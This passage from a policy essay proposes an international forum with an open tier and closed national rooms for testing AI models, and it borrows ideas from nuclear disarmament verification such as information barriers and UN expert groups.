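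A closed forum could examine the evidence properly, but other countries would have little reason to accept its verdicts. If officials from a few nuclear-armed states decided in secret which AI models the rest of the world could use, people elsewhere might reasonably suspect them of protecting their own companies. The Asilomar principles call for governance that includes the whole world. Participants in VERTIC's workshops on nuclear disarmament in Vienna and Pretoria wanted the UN General Assembly to authorize any new expert group, so that all states would feel it was theirs. They also recognized that national security would limit what the group could do.

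Broad support for such a group does not settle how it should work. Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group on verifying nuclear disarmament, inspired by the seismologists' example. At a 2024 consultation described in VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), diplomats and experts were still asking who would belong to it, where it would sit and who would pay.

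A forum could split its work between an open tier and a closed tier. The open tier would admit experts from any country and handle only publishable material. The closed tier would probably have to consist of separate national groups, since American and Chinese weapons experts could not work in the same one. Hersman's proposed center could serve as the American group.

| | Open tier | Closed national rooms |
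|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent scientists, developers and officials from any country | Cleared specialists and a few cleared company staff |
| Material | Test methods, harmless substitute tasks, results from downloadable models | Unreleased models, intelligence about attackers, exact bottlenecks |
| Output | Common standards, joint trials, a list of emergency contacts | Advice to the developer and government, plus a short public notice |

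The open tier could copy some of its rules from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026). The UN General Assembly established that panel in 2025, and it includes American and Chinese scientists. Its job is to record where scientists agree and disagree. If the 1959 seismologists had worked this way, they could have published both lines, without having to choose one, and explained which readings caused the difference.

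Very little information should pass from the closed rooms to the open tier. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Dahlman describes work by Britain and Norway on "information barriers," which let inspectors check a sealed object without seeing the sensitive measurements. Members of a closed room could likewise publish only a short notice with the result: over the threshold, under it or inconclusive.

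Outsiders would have to take the notice on trust, which is an obvious weakness. In 1959 the scientists disagreed even though both sides could see the same readings, and here one side would see none. Joint trials on downloadable models could show that the testers in a closed room were competent, but not that they were honest about a model they wanted their country to sell. Inspectors can partly solve this problem by building the information barrier together and examining it before use. The forum's members could write the testing software together in the same way, though they would still have to trust the testers in each room to run it on the right model.

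The open tier might also become a way to placate countries without a closed room while giving them little influence. To prevent this, its members would need some real power, such as deciding the wording of the public notice and approving changes to the common tests. Governments could also agree not to use a test that the open tier had rejected as unsound.

A forum with an open tier and a closed tier still seems better than one with a single tier. The open tier could start work before any government agreed to share secrets, and would produce something useful even if China or the United States never set up a closed tier. The James Martin Center's April 2027 conference would be a good place to choose the model and tasks for a first joint trial.
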